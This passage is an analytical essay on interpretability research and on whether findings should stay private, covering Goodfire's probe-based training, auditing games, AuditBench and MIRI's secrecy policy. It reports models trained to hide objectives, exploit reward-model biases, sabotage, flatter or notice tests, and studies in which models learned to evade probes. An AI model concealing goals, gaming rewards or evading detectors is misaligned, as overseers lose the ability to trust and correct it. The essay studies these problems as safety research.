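His example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, which supplies a list of features and a direction $d_i$ for each. Let $g_t$ be the change in the residual stream at token $t$ that would make the text more likely, and $f_{i,t}$ the activity of feature $i$ at that token. For a text of $T$ tokens, the score

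$$a_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

estimates how strongly the text trains feature $i$. The pirate text strengthened features for pirate talk, but also features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So". Eventually McGrath wants a language model to read such lists during training and decide, following written principles, which lessons to keep.

Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the training data still contain pirate talk and the model soon learns to produce it using other parts of the network. Goodfire's rule is therefore "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight should change). *Inoculation prompting* follows this rule. The developer includes an instruction to talk like a pirate in the training examples and removes it afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the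 pirate talk, training does less to make it the model's default.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply the same idea to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. In theory this training turns the original model $\pi_0$ into

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward implied by the preferences, and $\beta$ limits how far the model may change. If the preferred answers tend to be cheerful, part of the reward is for cheerfulness. Subtracting an estimate of that part, such as a probe's score, removes the incentive. An accurate, cheerful answer with a reward of 5, of which 2 is for cheerfulness, would then get 3, the same as an accurate, sober one.

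The Goodfire team tested this by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a model's training data. Subtracting a score, inoculation prompting and steering the model's activations all worked fairly reliably. Filtering out the offending tokens worked less well for diffuse traits. The team also found that training on Dolci, a public preference dataset, made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Goodfire used open training data and code from Ai2, a research institute. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved the wider gains in capabilities.

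### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first demonstration of intentional design concerned hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high score, so it needs a score for every attempt, and checking facts on the web that often is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes instead:

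1. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, wrote long answers to questions about history, biology, law and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out the factual claims and labelled each as supported or false.
2. The team used the labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One locates factual claims, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.
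3. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, a separate prompt asked Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes scored the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as the copy processed the response.
5. The probe's score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, became the reward. Training changed the working model over 360 steps but never changed the copy.

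In the final test, the trained model wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes helped select one. This system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which kept early mistakes from causing later ones. The remaining 13 came from repairing the flagged claims themselves.

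Much of the reduction in hallucinations didn't require reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, reports that inserting corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9% even with the original model.

The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by a point or less, while the tenth, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The detector still missed 44% of the trained model's false claims, and 42% of the responses to the claims it caught were inadequate. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so its mistakes could have affected both, although the team also checked the labels by hand.

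Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and the team estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. A company that can train for accuracy this cheaply gains in capabilities as well as safety.

### Why the probe reads a frozen copy

The most direct way to train against a probe is to run it on the model being trained and compute the weight changes that would lower the probe's score. McGrath calls this an "extremely bad idea" in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with him and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The calculation gives the exact shift in activations that would stop the probe from firing, and the model can still make false claims after that shift.

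In Goodfire's experiment, reward probes scored the model's text by reading the activations of a frozen copy, so the model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations unless its text changed too. It could still have learned wordings that the probes scored wrongly, but learning to correct its mistakes was apparently easier. The probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the copy.

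Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this might change with more training. McGrath said that the text became incoherent before the probe failed, and that the team stopped there. The researchers could also check the probes against Gemini's web searches. Nobody has a comparable check for secret deception, and Balsam advised against using the method to make models less deceptive.

### Removing weights used for memorised text

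Goodfire researchers have also edited finished models without further training. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the weights a model uses to recite passages from its training data word for word. These weights matter a lot for one passage and hardly at all for other text, so changing them slightly does less harm, on average over a large sample, than changing weights that serve general skills. The team measured this as *curvature*, or how sharply a model's errors increase as its weights move in a given direction.

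They split each weight matrix $W$ into components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature}_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

Each component connects a pattern $v_j$ in the matrix's inputs with a pattern $u_i$ in the error signals at its output. $C_{ij}$ is the component's size, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly $u_i$ and $v_j$ occur in the sample. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, the team kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total and deleted the rest.

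| Task | Share of original accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

Editing the model raised its scores on some reasoning tasks by up to 6% of the original, but made its arithmetic worse. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

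The edit made the model worse overall, raising its perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. A developer who wants a model that reasons well and looks up its facts elsewhere might accept this loss. In an image classifier, a similar edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, but the team had deliberately trained this classifier on data with 10% random labels. A classifier trained on correct labels scored 77.2%.

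The team published its method and code. One of its four members was Bushnaq, who in 2023 had suggested confidentiality agreements for interpretability research.

Another Goodfire project more clearly improved a model's capabilities. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that a model that designs materials produced about 30% more viable candidates with help from feedback from its own internals.

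### Does training wear out the detector?

Many AI safety researchers object to using interpretability to train models, whether or not anyone publishes the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector fires, the training partly improves the model's behaviour and partly makes the bad behaviour harder to detect.

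The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose 20 of 100 models would be deceptive and a detector catches 90% of them, so two slip through. Training against the detector might reduce the number of deceptive models to five, but if the detector then catches only 10% of them, four or five slip through. The models are more honest on average, yet developers are more likely to release a deceptive one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the research can reduce safety even if it achieves its aim and stays private.

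Critics therefore want to reserve interpretability for testing finished models. McGrath suggests using some interpretability methods in training and others in testing. Methods used in training have to run on little compute, whereas a test before release can use much more, for example by having AI agents spend a long time investigating a model. But McGrath admits that the methods may share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, in which case training against one could weaken the others. He also calls all such solutions hypothetical.

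Nanda defended research on these methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Developers already train models on their outputs, which are also an imperfect guide to what developers want, and Nanda saw no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Nanda also doubted that interpretability was yet much of a test to protect, since probes for detecting misuse were the only methods reading internals that had done anything important. The risk also depends on the purpose of the training, since training a model to write tidier code seemed much less likely to damage later audits than training it to be safe.

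Nanda helped develop *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which removes the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked on *preventative steering*, which adds the direction for an unwanted trait during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Nanda thought leading developers were unlikely to use such methods on their main models soon, because adapting their training software would be a "massive pain". One commenter disagreed and estimated that adding a probe would take at most a few days. According to another comment, reward models, which developers have long used to score answers, are basically probes on a network's last layer.

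A critic replied to Nanda that companies tend to assume a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that outsiders could easily run the tests. Outsiders can only test a technique they know about, which is a reason to publish it. Days after Goodfire released its paper, the research organisation FAR AI published a broader study of training with probes, in which some set-ups did produce models that evaded detection.

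*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers evidence for both sides. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen trained small open models against probes that read the model as it learned. When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to evade them and remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, the models' behaviour improved, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty, although Nanda had feared that regular updates would make models harder to probe. However, the improved models often reinterpreted harmful requests instead of refusing them. For example, one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

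The fixed probes' failure doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because Goodfire's probe read a frozen network, while the network that the fixed probes read changed.

### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models. But Byrnes argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that a different kind of AI could avoid the problem, and uses human compassion as an example. People feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. Yet people don't usually learn to stop noticing that their friends are suffering.

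Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In a simplified version, the belief system represents a plan as a list of numbers $b$, and the desire system gives it the value

$$v = w\cdot b$$

Reward changes only the weights $w$. The belief system, which produces $b$, learns from whether its predictions come true. A detector that reads $b$ can therefore influence the system's goals without directly training it to disguise its beliefs. In a language model, the same weights determine both goals and beliefs, so training on the detector's output can change the activations that the detector reads.

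A few days later, Byrnes added the correction that if a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector turns up by chance, reward will make it more common, even though nothing pushed the system to invent it. Byrnes still considered the design worth studying, but not a sure way to make AI safe.

Goodfire's frozen copy provides part of this protection, since the reward can't alter the network that the detector reads. But the reward can alter everything in the model that writes the text, and Byrnes's correction also applies. If that model happens to make a false claim that the copy misjudges, training will reinforce the claim.

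### Private findings in products

Closure is meant to prevent $C_2$, the harm from outsiders' use of a finding, but it may not do so if a company sells the use of a method without revealing how the method works. Goodfire withholds some of its methods, partly for commercial reasons, but sells their benefits. It uses its "model design environment" for its own research and with customers, for purposes that include training. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises its product Silico as the first platform for intentional model design. Silico began as an internal tool and costs companies $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Projects with Goodfire's own engineers can cost over a million dollars.

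Suppose a company's products already cause a share $q$ of the harm $C_2$ and bring none of the extra safety value of publishing. This lowers the value of closure in the same way as a purely harmful leak, with $q$ replacing the chance of a leak. With the earlier invented numbers, closure is worth nothing when $q$ reaches 0.25, and publishing is better once $q$ passes 0.625. Unlike with a leak, the company decides how much gets out.

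If a developer uses interpretability to train its own powerful models, detectors that become unreliable as a result raise $C_1$, the harm from insiders' use. Keeping the method private doesn't reduce that harm. Publishing it could lead other developers to copy it, but could also help someone discover that it has made a detector unreliable.

A team has to decide whether to use the result of its research, as well as whether to do the research and whether to publish it. It can test a method on a small model without applying it to a powerful one. McGrath said that nobody should yet use Goodfire's techniques to train a leading model, and that auditors would first have to show they can still find problems in models trained this way.

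Such restraint depends on who owns the method. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had talked to Goodfire several times that summer, while the company's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A purchase would have given OpenAI all of Goodfire's unpublished methods without a publication or a leak, though the talks don't show that OpenAI wanted to use interpretability to train its models.

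## What safety value survives when findings stay private

A developer that keeps an interpretability finding private can still use it. It has its own models' weights and training data, it can run a private monitor on their activations, and it can delay a model that looks dangerous. None of this requires outsiders to know how the method works. These uses make up most of $S_1$, the safety value inside the closed circle. The size of $S_1$ depends on how well developers can audit their own models, which several experiments since 2025 have tried to measure.

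### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game" to test whether investigators could uncover an objective that a model had learned to conceal. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. These biases lead reward models to score some habits too highly.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic made the original model. The company first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit most of them and to hide its objective. In the replication, the model's habits included adding needless decimal places and ending unrelated answers with film recommendations. The researchers held a few biases back from the second stage. If a model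 exploits those too, it has learned a general objective rather than just a list of habits.

Four teams of people then had to work out what was wrong with the model. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* reports that several succeeded, and that some of these made good use of interpretability tools. AI agents later attempted the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to success.

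All of this took place inside one company, so such an audit can work even if its findings stay private. Insiders also had an advantage, because they could train their sparse autoencoder on the audited model's own data.

Interpretability tools did worse in later tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator using ordinary chat alone identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. They also tested the investigator with one extra tool at a time. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts and did not use the tested model's internals. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

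Interpretability tools helped with one group of models, those that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had only the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. The model in Anthropic's original game was also trained on invented documents, so the game may have made interpretability look more useful than it usually is.

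### Audits before a release

A system card describes a model and the tests run on it. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, and Anthropic drew on the card's tests when it decided to release the model. The auditing agents, including the one that could read activations, helped with the Claude 4 audits. But the findings that the assessment reports in detail came from a different agent, which held hundreds of conversations with the model. Internal analysis was part of the evidence behind the release, but probably not the decisive part.

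A few months later, Anthropic used interpretability to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* spends more than twenty pages on internal analysis, much of it about this problem. The researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, then checked how it behaved in longer audits and in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Nanda describes this as a success for simple steering in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic has continued this work. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* recounts that the company's 2026 card for Claude Mythos covers a search of the activations for awareness of testing that the model never put into words.

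This kind of steering needs access to the weights and nothing from outsiders, so it works as well in a closed group as in an open one. It also does something that conversation with the model can't easily do, which matters for estimating $S_1$ because a private interpretability method is worth only what it adds to the company's other tests. Those tests can be good. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic auditor examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly from their behaviour. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide, and people want interpretability to catch models that have.

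A company can also publish the outcome of an audit while keeping some of the methods private. Outsiders can then at least question the verdict, though this gets harder the less the company reveals about its methods. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, praises the card for its honesty but argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model noticed it was being tested. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so they may have agreed because they shared assumptions. The post concludes that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

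### Who else needed the finding

Auditing your own model does nothing about anyone else's. Suppose developer $i$ has a small chance $p_i$ of causing a catastrophe, and a new auditing method removes a fraction $r$ of that chance wherever someone uses it. Developer 1 discovers the method. If it published, developers responsible for a fraction $a$ of the remaining risk would adopt it. The share of the safety value that survives closure is then

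$$\frac{S_1}{S_1+S_2}=\frac{r\,p_1}{r\,p_1+a\,r\sum_{i>1}p_i}=\frac{p_1}{p_1+a\sum_{i>1}p_i}$$

With invented values of 1% for developer 1, 5% for all the others together and $a=0.4$, a third of the value survives. The quality of the method, $r$, cancels out, so a better method loses the same share of its value as a worse one, but more in absolute terms.

Companies that invest in interpretability are probably more careful than average, which makes $p_1$ small and suggests that keeping findings private loses most of their safety value. But the careless companies, which carry most of the risk, may not use a published method, in which case $a$ is small too. If reckless developers would ignore safety research anyway, little safety value is lost by keeping it from them.

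Regulators need findings for a different purpose, to decide whether to believe a developer. A company can show them its results in confidence, without full publication, as long as someone outside the company can check the method. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that many public interpretability findings already go unused in medicine and autonomous vehicles because the people responsible there can't certify the findings as valid.

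Keeping a finding private loses the most safety value when the finding would have settled an argument. Amodei observes that nobody has caught a model thinking deceitful, power-hungry thoughts in a realistic setting, which leaves only theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Because the models are opaque, the dispute continues and support for precautions is hard to win. If a company found clear evidence of such thoughts inside a model but announced only its conclusion, sceptics could reply that the company promotes itself as the responsible one, or that its method is unreliable. If it announced that its models were harmless, the worried side would have an equally good reply. To change many minds, the company would have to let its opponents repeat the analysis, preferably on other models too, so almost all of the safety value of such a finding is in $S_2$.

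Amodei thinks it is too early for laws that require interpretability audits, because nobody knows what such laws should require. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they can learn from each other and the public can see which ones are behaving responsibly. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and invited competitors who didn't like that to invest in it too. A company seeking that advantage has a reason unrelated to safety to keep its best methods private.

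### One insight or many users

In a 2023 reply to Soares, one writer argued that interpretability is a technology, which improves as people use it, and that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they think of interpretability as a theory. With a theory, someone eventually has the decisive insight, and a closed group that has it can use it in full. The writer's examples of technologies were cars, which improved through a very long series of small changes, and PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks. PyTorch improved because thousands of people complained, corrected a line of the documentation or rewrote a component. The writer hoped for an interpretability package that everyone who uses PyTorch would also use, but conceded that the truth must be some mixture of the two pictures.

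The difference is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a tool starts out with many faults, and each correction removes 1% of those that are left. After $n$ corrections the remaining share is

$$(1-0.01)^n$$

A closed team that makes 50 corrections still has 61% of the faults, while an open community that makes 300 has 5%. If instead a single insight removes 90% of the faults, both groups are down to 10% as soon as they have it, so the number of users hardly matters.

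So far the field's history looks more like the second picture. Sparse autoencoders came closest to a decisive insight. Anthropic and others adopted the technique from signal processing at about the same time, and Anthropic later found over 30 million features in one commercial model. Many researchers hoped that a little more work would make models easy to read, but users kept finding defects. One is *absorption*, where a feature that should respond to a concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. Matryoshka autoencoders, which make a fairly small change to the training procedure, have since reduced absorption considerably.

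In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover the right evidence and still not help, because the AI investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Problems like these only show up when someone tries to use the tool for a task.

A large developer can supply many users itself, though, and a company that sells access to a private tool, as Goodfire does, hears its customers' complaints. But it loses the repairs that outsiders would have made to the code. A decisive insight may also still come, and the history of autoencoders would then be a poor guide.

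### Six months faster, with better tools

According to the same reply, a world with good interpretability tools everywhere would be preferable to a slower world without them, even if the tools brought capabilities forward by six months.

Let the risk of catastrophe in the slower world be 1. Suppose good tools would prevent a fraction $t$ of catastrophes if every developer acted on what they showed, and developers responsible for a fraction $u$ of the risk do act. Suppose also that losing six months of preparation multiplies the risk by $1+\delta$. The faster world is safer if

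$$(1-tu)(1+\delta)<1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad tu>\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}$$

If the lost months raise the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, the tools have to prevent about 9% of catastrophes in practice to offset this. Tools that could prevent 30% if every developer acted on their results would prevent 15% if the developers who did so accounted for half the risk, which is enough, but only 6% if those developers accounted for a fifth of it.

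So the comparison depends partly on $u$, and the writer assumed its value. People in the faster world do study their models, to improve them. A developer in a hurry might look, see something worrying and release the model anyway. The value of $\delta$ is just as uncertain. Six months may matter little if nobody would use them, or a great deal if they come at the end, when researchers have dangerous models to study and governments have started to pay attention. It also matters whether the tools take away six months once or make capabilities advance faster from then on.

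The two worlds also leave out the option that Soares recommended, in which only a closed circle has the tools, and capabilities don't speed up. The following numbers are invented, with $\delta$ set to 0.1 in the faster world and the circle's members accounting for a quarter of the risk.

| World | $t$ | $u$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, no tools | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Six months faster, half act on the tools | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.935 |
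| Six months faster, a fifth act on the tools | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.034 |
| Closed circle, tools equally good | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| Closed circle, weaker tools | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.975 |

Keeping the findings private is slightly better than the best open case if a closed group can make the tools equally good, but publishing is better by a wider margin if the tools suffer from having few users. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about publication because one expects a single insight and the other expects years of tinkering. The table favors privacy in one respect, since it assumes that members of the closed group don't use the tools to speed up their own work.

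### What a closed group would have missed

Publishing lets people coordinate, build on each other's results and get credit for their own, and Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers check and explain their work more carefully if they know that others will read it. Outside readers are also useful in interpretability because a wrong explanation can make a dangerous model look safe. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, though there may be one in the other 70%. They want every report to state how much of the model it covers, but a closed group may have nobody who insists on this.

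Three teams in succession gave accounts of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. Lan and colleagues point out that the first two accounts had both passed peer review. Because their methods differed, the two could not be compared until the third team found a common framework.

Small choices of method can have this effect. Take the kind of test that Arora and colleagues ran on Mamba, in which researchers spoil the input and then restore some of the original activations. If they restore component $k$, its score is

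$$\Delta_k = F(\text{spoiled input, } k \text{ restored}) - F(\text{spoiled input})$$

where $F$ measures how well the model is doing. One common $F$ is the gap between the raw scores of the right answer and a particular wrong one. Another is the probability of the right answer. Suppose there are three possible answers (right, wrong and other), all with a raw score of 0 on the spoiled input. Restoring component A changes the scores to 2, 1 and 0. Restoring component B changes them to 0, −2 and 0. By the gap, B matters more, with 2 against 1. By probability, A does, because it lifts the right answer from 33% to 67% and B lifts it only to 47%. Neither measure is wrong. A team that always uses the same one will get consistent results and may never notice how much they depend on it.

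If the first account of the algebra networks had stayed inside one research group, that group might still believe it. The group could ask a second internal team to check, but colleagues often share software, measures and assumptions. These networks were also tiny, and larger ones will be harder to check.

Openness doesn't guarantee correction either. Lan and colleagues complain that failed replications and small counterexamples are scattered across forum posts, Twitter threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers don't find them. They also complain that researchers get little credit for this work. They propose a shared platform where people could review a study at any time after publication, but note that the leading experts already verify their own work thoroughly. A first-rate closed team may well make fewer mistakes than the average open team but take longer to find them.

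Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders is a more expensive example. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones of a kind absent from the detector's training data. An ordinary probe on the activations was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

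DeepMind's team called this disheartening, but not enough to change course on its own. Other groups had reported similar disappointments with other kinds of probing, with removing knowledge from models and with steering, and the team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority because of those added reports. It also suggested that the field had invested too much in autoencoders.

An example with invented numbers shows why the outside results mattered. Suppose the team initially put the odds that autoencoders would become a major advance at 4 to 1 in favour, and that each negative result is half as likely if this is true as if it is false. The team's own result lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and continuing still looks sensible. Three more independent results lower them to 1 to 4, or 20%. A closed group would have only its own result and would stay at 67%. It would know that its autoencoders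 had failed at one task, but not whether the fault lay with the task, its training methods or the whole approach.

Outsiders also tested the measures used to judge autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that in many settings, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored about as well on common quality measures as autoencoders trained on real models. A private team that relied on those measures could have seen its scores rise for years without discovering this flaw. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data with known features, and autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

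In DeepMind's one success, the autoencoders helped the team spot accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as a tendency to end in brackets. But according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, simpler methods can find such flaws about as well.

None of this required DeepMind to publish its own result. A group that keeps its findings private can still read everyone else's papers, so if the other groups publish, it loses only the comments on its own work. If the whole field had gone private, there would have been no parallel results to read. The loss therefore grows with the number of groups that keep their findings private, which a team deciding alone will tend to overlook.

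### Findings that publication weakens

For some findings, secrecy protects the safety value. Let $D$ be the part of the insiders' safety value that publication would destroy. The comparison between publishing and closure becomes

$$V_{\text{publish}}-V_{\text{closed}}=(1-L)\,(S_2-C_2-D)$$

Even a finding with no use for capabilities ($C_2=0$) can then be worth keeping private. If outsiders would gain 3 from its publication and insiders would lose 4, publishing makes things worse by 1, unless the finding would leak anyway.

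Tests are the clearest example of findings that keep their safety value when they stay private. Hobbhahn and Chan worried about "leaking the alignment test set". If researchers publish their best tests for deception, developers may train their models until they pass. The models would then be free of the kinds of deception the researchers had thought of, but nobody would know whether they had other kinds. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested keeping some tests private. Comparing results on private and published tests can also show how much less reliable the published ones have become. Suppose an auditor writes 200 test scenarios of similar difficulty and publishes half of them. If a new model behaves well in 95% of the published scenarios and 70% of the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the published half, deliberately or not, and the 70% figure is more reliable.

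Auditing games depend on secrecy too. A human auditor can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, which is one reason Anthropic uses them. But the company admits that it developed its agents on the same game it later used to test them, so the 42% may be too high. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reduced this problem by developing their tools on only 12 of their 56 models. They have published all 56 with their training data, which lets anyone compare auditing methods on equal terms but also makes the answers public.

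Detectors, like tests, can become less reliable, because a developer that knows about a detector can train against it. Goodfire and others have found mixed results from such training. Secrecy prevents this only if the detector's owner is not the model's developer. An outside auditor's private detector would therefore be better protected than a developer's, which is one reason it matters who has access to private findings.

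Safeguards are a third case. A published account of how a model recognises dangerous requests helps people who want to get around that safeguard, particularly if they have the model's weights. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, to withhold them where necessary, and to let the developer fix a weakness before describing it. But they also recommend testing every safeguard against opponents who know exactly how it works, and combining different kinds of safeguard. A safeguard that passes such a test has a small $D$, and its owner loses little by publishing how it works.

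They deny that any of this justifies restricting interpretability research itself. They argue that better understanding of complex systems has usually helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets independent researchers find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. This is compatible with keeping a few findings private, at least for a while, because the research can continue without every result being published. But their argument is about attacks on safeguards, so it doesn't answer Soares's worry about capabilities.

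### AI systems as readers

Language models learn from the internet, which includes research about language models. Hobbhahn and Chan expected future systems to read about how they work and how people test them, and doubted that any filter on the training data would catch everything. They considered this risk much less important than the effect on capabilities. In 2026, Barez and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable models may learn to make their internals harder to read once methods for reading them are public. Better methods would then lead to better concealment, with no clear end to the cycle.

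No one has shown a model doing this because of a paper in its training data, but the auditing experiments show that models act on information in their training documents. In the open replication of Anthropic's game, the model also exploited biases that appeared only in documents, because the researchers had held them back from the later training. In AuditBench, 40,000 invented documents about a model's supposed behaviour were enough to produce that behaviour. Both experiments used a very large number of documents, all on one subject and written for the purpose, whereas a real interpretability paper is a tiny fraction of the training text. A widely discussed detector might still accumulate thousands of pages of commentary.

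The hidden behaviours in AuditBench, which are the test's answers, are now public, so an AI investigator trained next year may recognise the models without investigating. Whoever runs the benchmark then will need new models or a private set.

A finding kept off the internet may still reach AI systems. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess the alignment of new models. For their sabotage experiment, Treutlein and colleagues started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 further trained on the company's internal knowledge. A team that wanted to hide a detector from such a model would have to keep it out of the files its own AI assistants can read and out of their training data.

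## Who may see a closed finding

A closed finding still has readers, who may belong to one research group, a company that also builds powerful models, a company that sells interpretability, or a network across several organisations. People would call the finding "private" in each case, but the effects differ. A leading AI company can immediately use an insight into how to build better models, while a nonprofit that trains no large models can do little with it.

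### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then led, stopped publishing most of its work. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was looking for a different way to build AI, so that it would be transparent from the start, rather than studying existing neural networks. But Soares already worried that understanding how to build controllable AI might also show people how to build stronger AI, and he later applied the same worry to interpretability.

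Soares explained the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. It shows how large an error could be but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory alone can't be used to recognise a cat in a photograph either, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Insights of that sort might advance capabilities in ways nobody could foresee, perhaps years later. Soares couldn't tell in advance which sort MIRI would find, so he preferred to wait.

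He also expected secrecy to make the research faster. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers only if they wanted to release it. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders, few of whom had found MIRI's earlier papers useful.

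Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money, get criticism and work with people elsewhere. He still thought it would speed up the research on balance. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the step was useful if only because it would produce data on the effects of such a policy.

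Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research also stayed private, although the institute released some theoretical work, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority.

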